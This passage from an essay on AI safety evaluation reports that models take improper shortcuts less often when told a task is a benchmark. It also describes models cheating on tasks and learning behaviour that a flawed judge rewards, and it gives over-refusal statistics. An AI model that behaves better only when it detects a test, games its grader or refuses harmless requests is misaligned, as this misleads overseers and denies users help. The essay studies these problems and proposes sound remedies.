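*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found no significant effect from telling AI agents only that they were being evaluated, but a large one from telling them what the evaluation measured. In a quick and tentative experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behavior. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley,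 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks. The improvement may be real, but some of it could be limited to situations that look like tests.

### Whether AI is worse placed than government

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that AI is unusually vulnerable to this distortion because a model adapts directly to its evaluation. Hospital managers had to understand a target, think of a way around it and get their staff to cooperate. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran. In AI, the score can become part of the reward that training maximizes, so a model can learn to exploit a flaw in the measure that no person has noticed.

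The argument is strong where the labels are the reward, as users' ratings were for GPT-4o, but weaker for a test that the developer keeps out of training. Companies normally test a fixed version of a model, which does not change by answering the questions, contrary to the essay's suggestion that models adapt even during an evaluation. The results influence later versions if developers train on them or use them to choose between candidate models. A company can limit both uses, whereas a health minister can't hide a target from the hospital managers who have to meet it.

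AI developers can also run an experiment that would be impossible in a hospital, by giving identical copies of a model the same task with and without signs that it is a test. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what a test was for. Test scores can therefore make a model look less safe than it is, whereas Volkswagen's emissions results made its cars look cleaner than they were.

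AI training can exploit a measure faster and more thoroughly than a bureaucracy can, but AI developers have better ways to prevent and detect this. Outsiders can rarely check whether a company uses these methods, because companies mostly report on themselves.

### Reporting harm and over-refusal together

The simplest remedy is to publish a harm rate and an over-refusal rate side by side. In the invented example below, a company tests three versions of a model on 1,000 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones that sound dangerous. Version B is Version A with an added rule that randomly refuses half the requests A would have answered. Version C is better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

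| Version | Harmful answers to dangerous requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 (6%) | 40 (4%) |
| B | 30 (3%) | 520 (52%) |
| C | 30 (3%) | 50 (5%) |

If the company published only the harm rate, B and C would look equally good, and the company could truthfully say that either one had halved harmful answers. The second column shows that B did this only by refusing more requests. B answers 480 of the harmless requests, compared with 960 for A. No real company would make its model refuse at random, but training a model to refuse requests containing words such as "kill" could have a similar effect.

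Real models differ in this way too. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates for 21 openly available models. The figures for four of them on OR-Bench are:

| Model | Harmful answers to toxic prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 0.00% | 9.47% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

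Falcon-3 has the lowest harm rate, 0.16 percentage points below Qwen's, but it refuses almost 12 times as many harmless prompts as Qwen. Airavata does badly on both measures, so frequent refusals do not guarantee safety.

Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). This is weaker evidence against a trade-off than it seems, because several models had harm rates near zero, which leaves little variation to compare. A larger comparison of safety benchmarks found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Whatever the correlation, readers can't work out one rate from the other, so they need both.

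A company that reports both harm and over-refusal rates can still game them by choosing an easy test of over-refusal. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it could have reported an over-refusal rate of 8.5% instead of 58.1%. It could also train its model to give vague answers that are neither harmful nor refusals, so graders should record whether each answer was useful. Al Hasan and Biswas also warn about the harm rate, because their two judge models gave largely similar ratings for over-refusal but substantially different ones for harmful answers.

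### Keeping tests and labels out of training

Unpublished questions that change regularly, as in PeerBench, make it harder to train a model toward a test. New questions can also reveal whether a model was trained toward the old ones. If it passes 98% of the old questions but only 90% of new ones of equal difficulty, familiarity may explain the gap. To check that the new questions aren't harder, the testers can try both sets on a model that has seen neither.

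Test questions are hard to keep secret when an evaluator tests a model on its developer's servers, because the developer receives them. The two need an agreement that the developer will not keep the questions. Rotating questions makes scores harder to compare over time, unless enough old questions remain to link one round to the next. *Issues in Science and Technology* proposes that every major evaluation should expire unless someone shows that it still works. This would remove tests that no longer work, but a company might use the rule to drop a test that had become embarrassing. Setting the expiry date before the first results are known would reduce that risk.

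A company should also separate the labels it uses for training from those it uses for reporting. If one judge model produces both, the AI model can learn behavior that the judge wrongly rewards, and that behavior will appear in the report as an improvement. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite research in which starting a response with an apology changed judges' preferences by up to 98%. A model trained with such a judge might learn to apologize before giving the same dangerous answer.

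Using different raters or a different judge model for the published figures would help to expose this. But two judge models may share a weakness, especially if they come from the same developer, so people should also check a sample. The separation between training and reporting labels also weakens over time, because when the reporting labels reveal a serious fault, the company ought to fix it, and those labels have then influenced training. The company therefore needs a reserve of prompts and labels that its developers don't see until the model is final.

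### Checking real use and borderline cases

Samples of real conversations are harder to prepare for than a fixed test, because users keep asking new things. They also show which requests are common. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of test prompts that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of requests and hateful or toxic content made up 0.14%. Multiplying each category's share of requests by the proportion of test prompts the model didn't refuse gives an estimated exposure about six times as high for hateful or toxic content. This estimate assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts, and it doesn't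 account for severity, so a company shouldn't use it alone to decide where to put its effort.

People who meet too many refusals may stop asking or switch to another product. Their requests then disappear from samples of real use, so over-refusal could seem to fall. A company can partly correct for this by continuing to test a fixed set of harmless requests.

Audits of borderline cases are the best defense against reclassification. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend that auditors inspect the items on which scorers disagree most, instead of relying on total scores. Requests that mention the user's own plans can be difficult to score, such as one asking how "I could" get someone's personal details by phone. Some scorers give more weight to the stated intention, and others to how specific the answer is.

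The auditors need to choose the cases themselves. The police inspectors found unrecorded crimes because they started from public reports rather than from recorded crimes. Likewise, auditors of a harm rate should draw cases from all responses, including those the company labeled harmless.

The direction of a company's disagreements with its auditors is more informative than disagreement alone, which doesn't prove gaming because careful people often differ over borderline responses. Suppose auditors relabel 500 borderline responses and disagree with the company on 50. If the company was more lenient in 26 cases and stricter in 24, the cause is probably ordinary uncertainty. If it was more lenient in 45 of the 50, either its raters understand the rule differently or someone has been moving the threshold, and the auditors should read the raters' instructions next.
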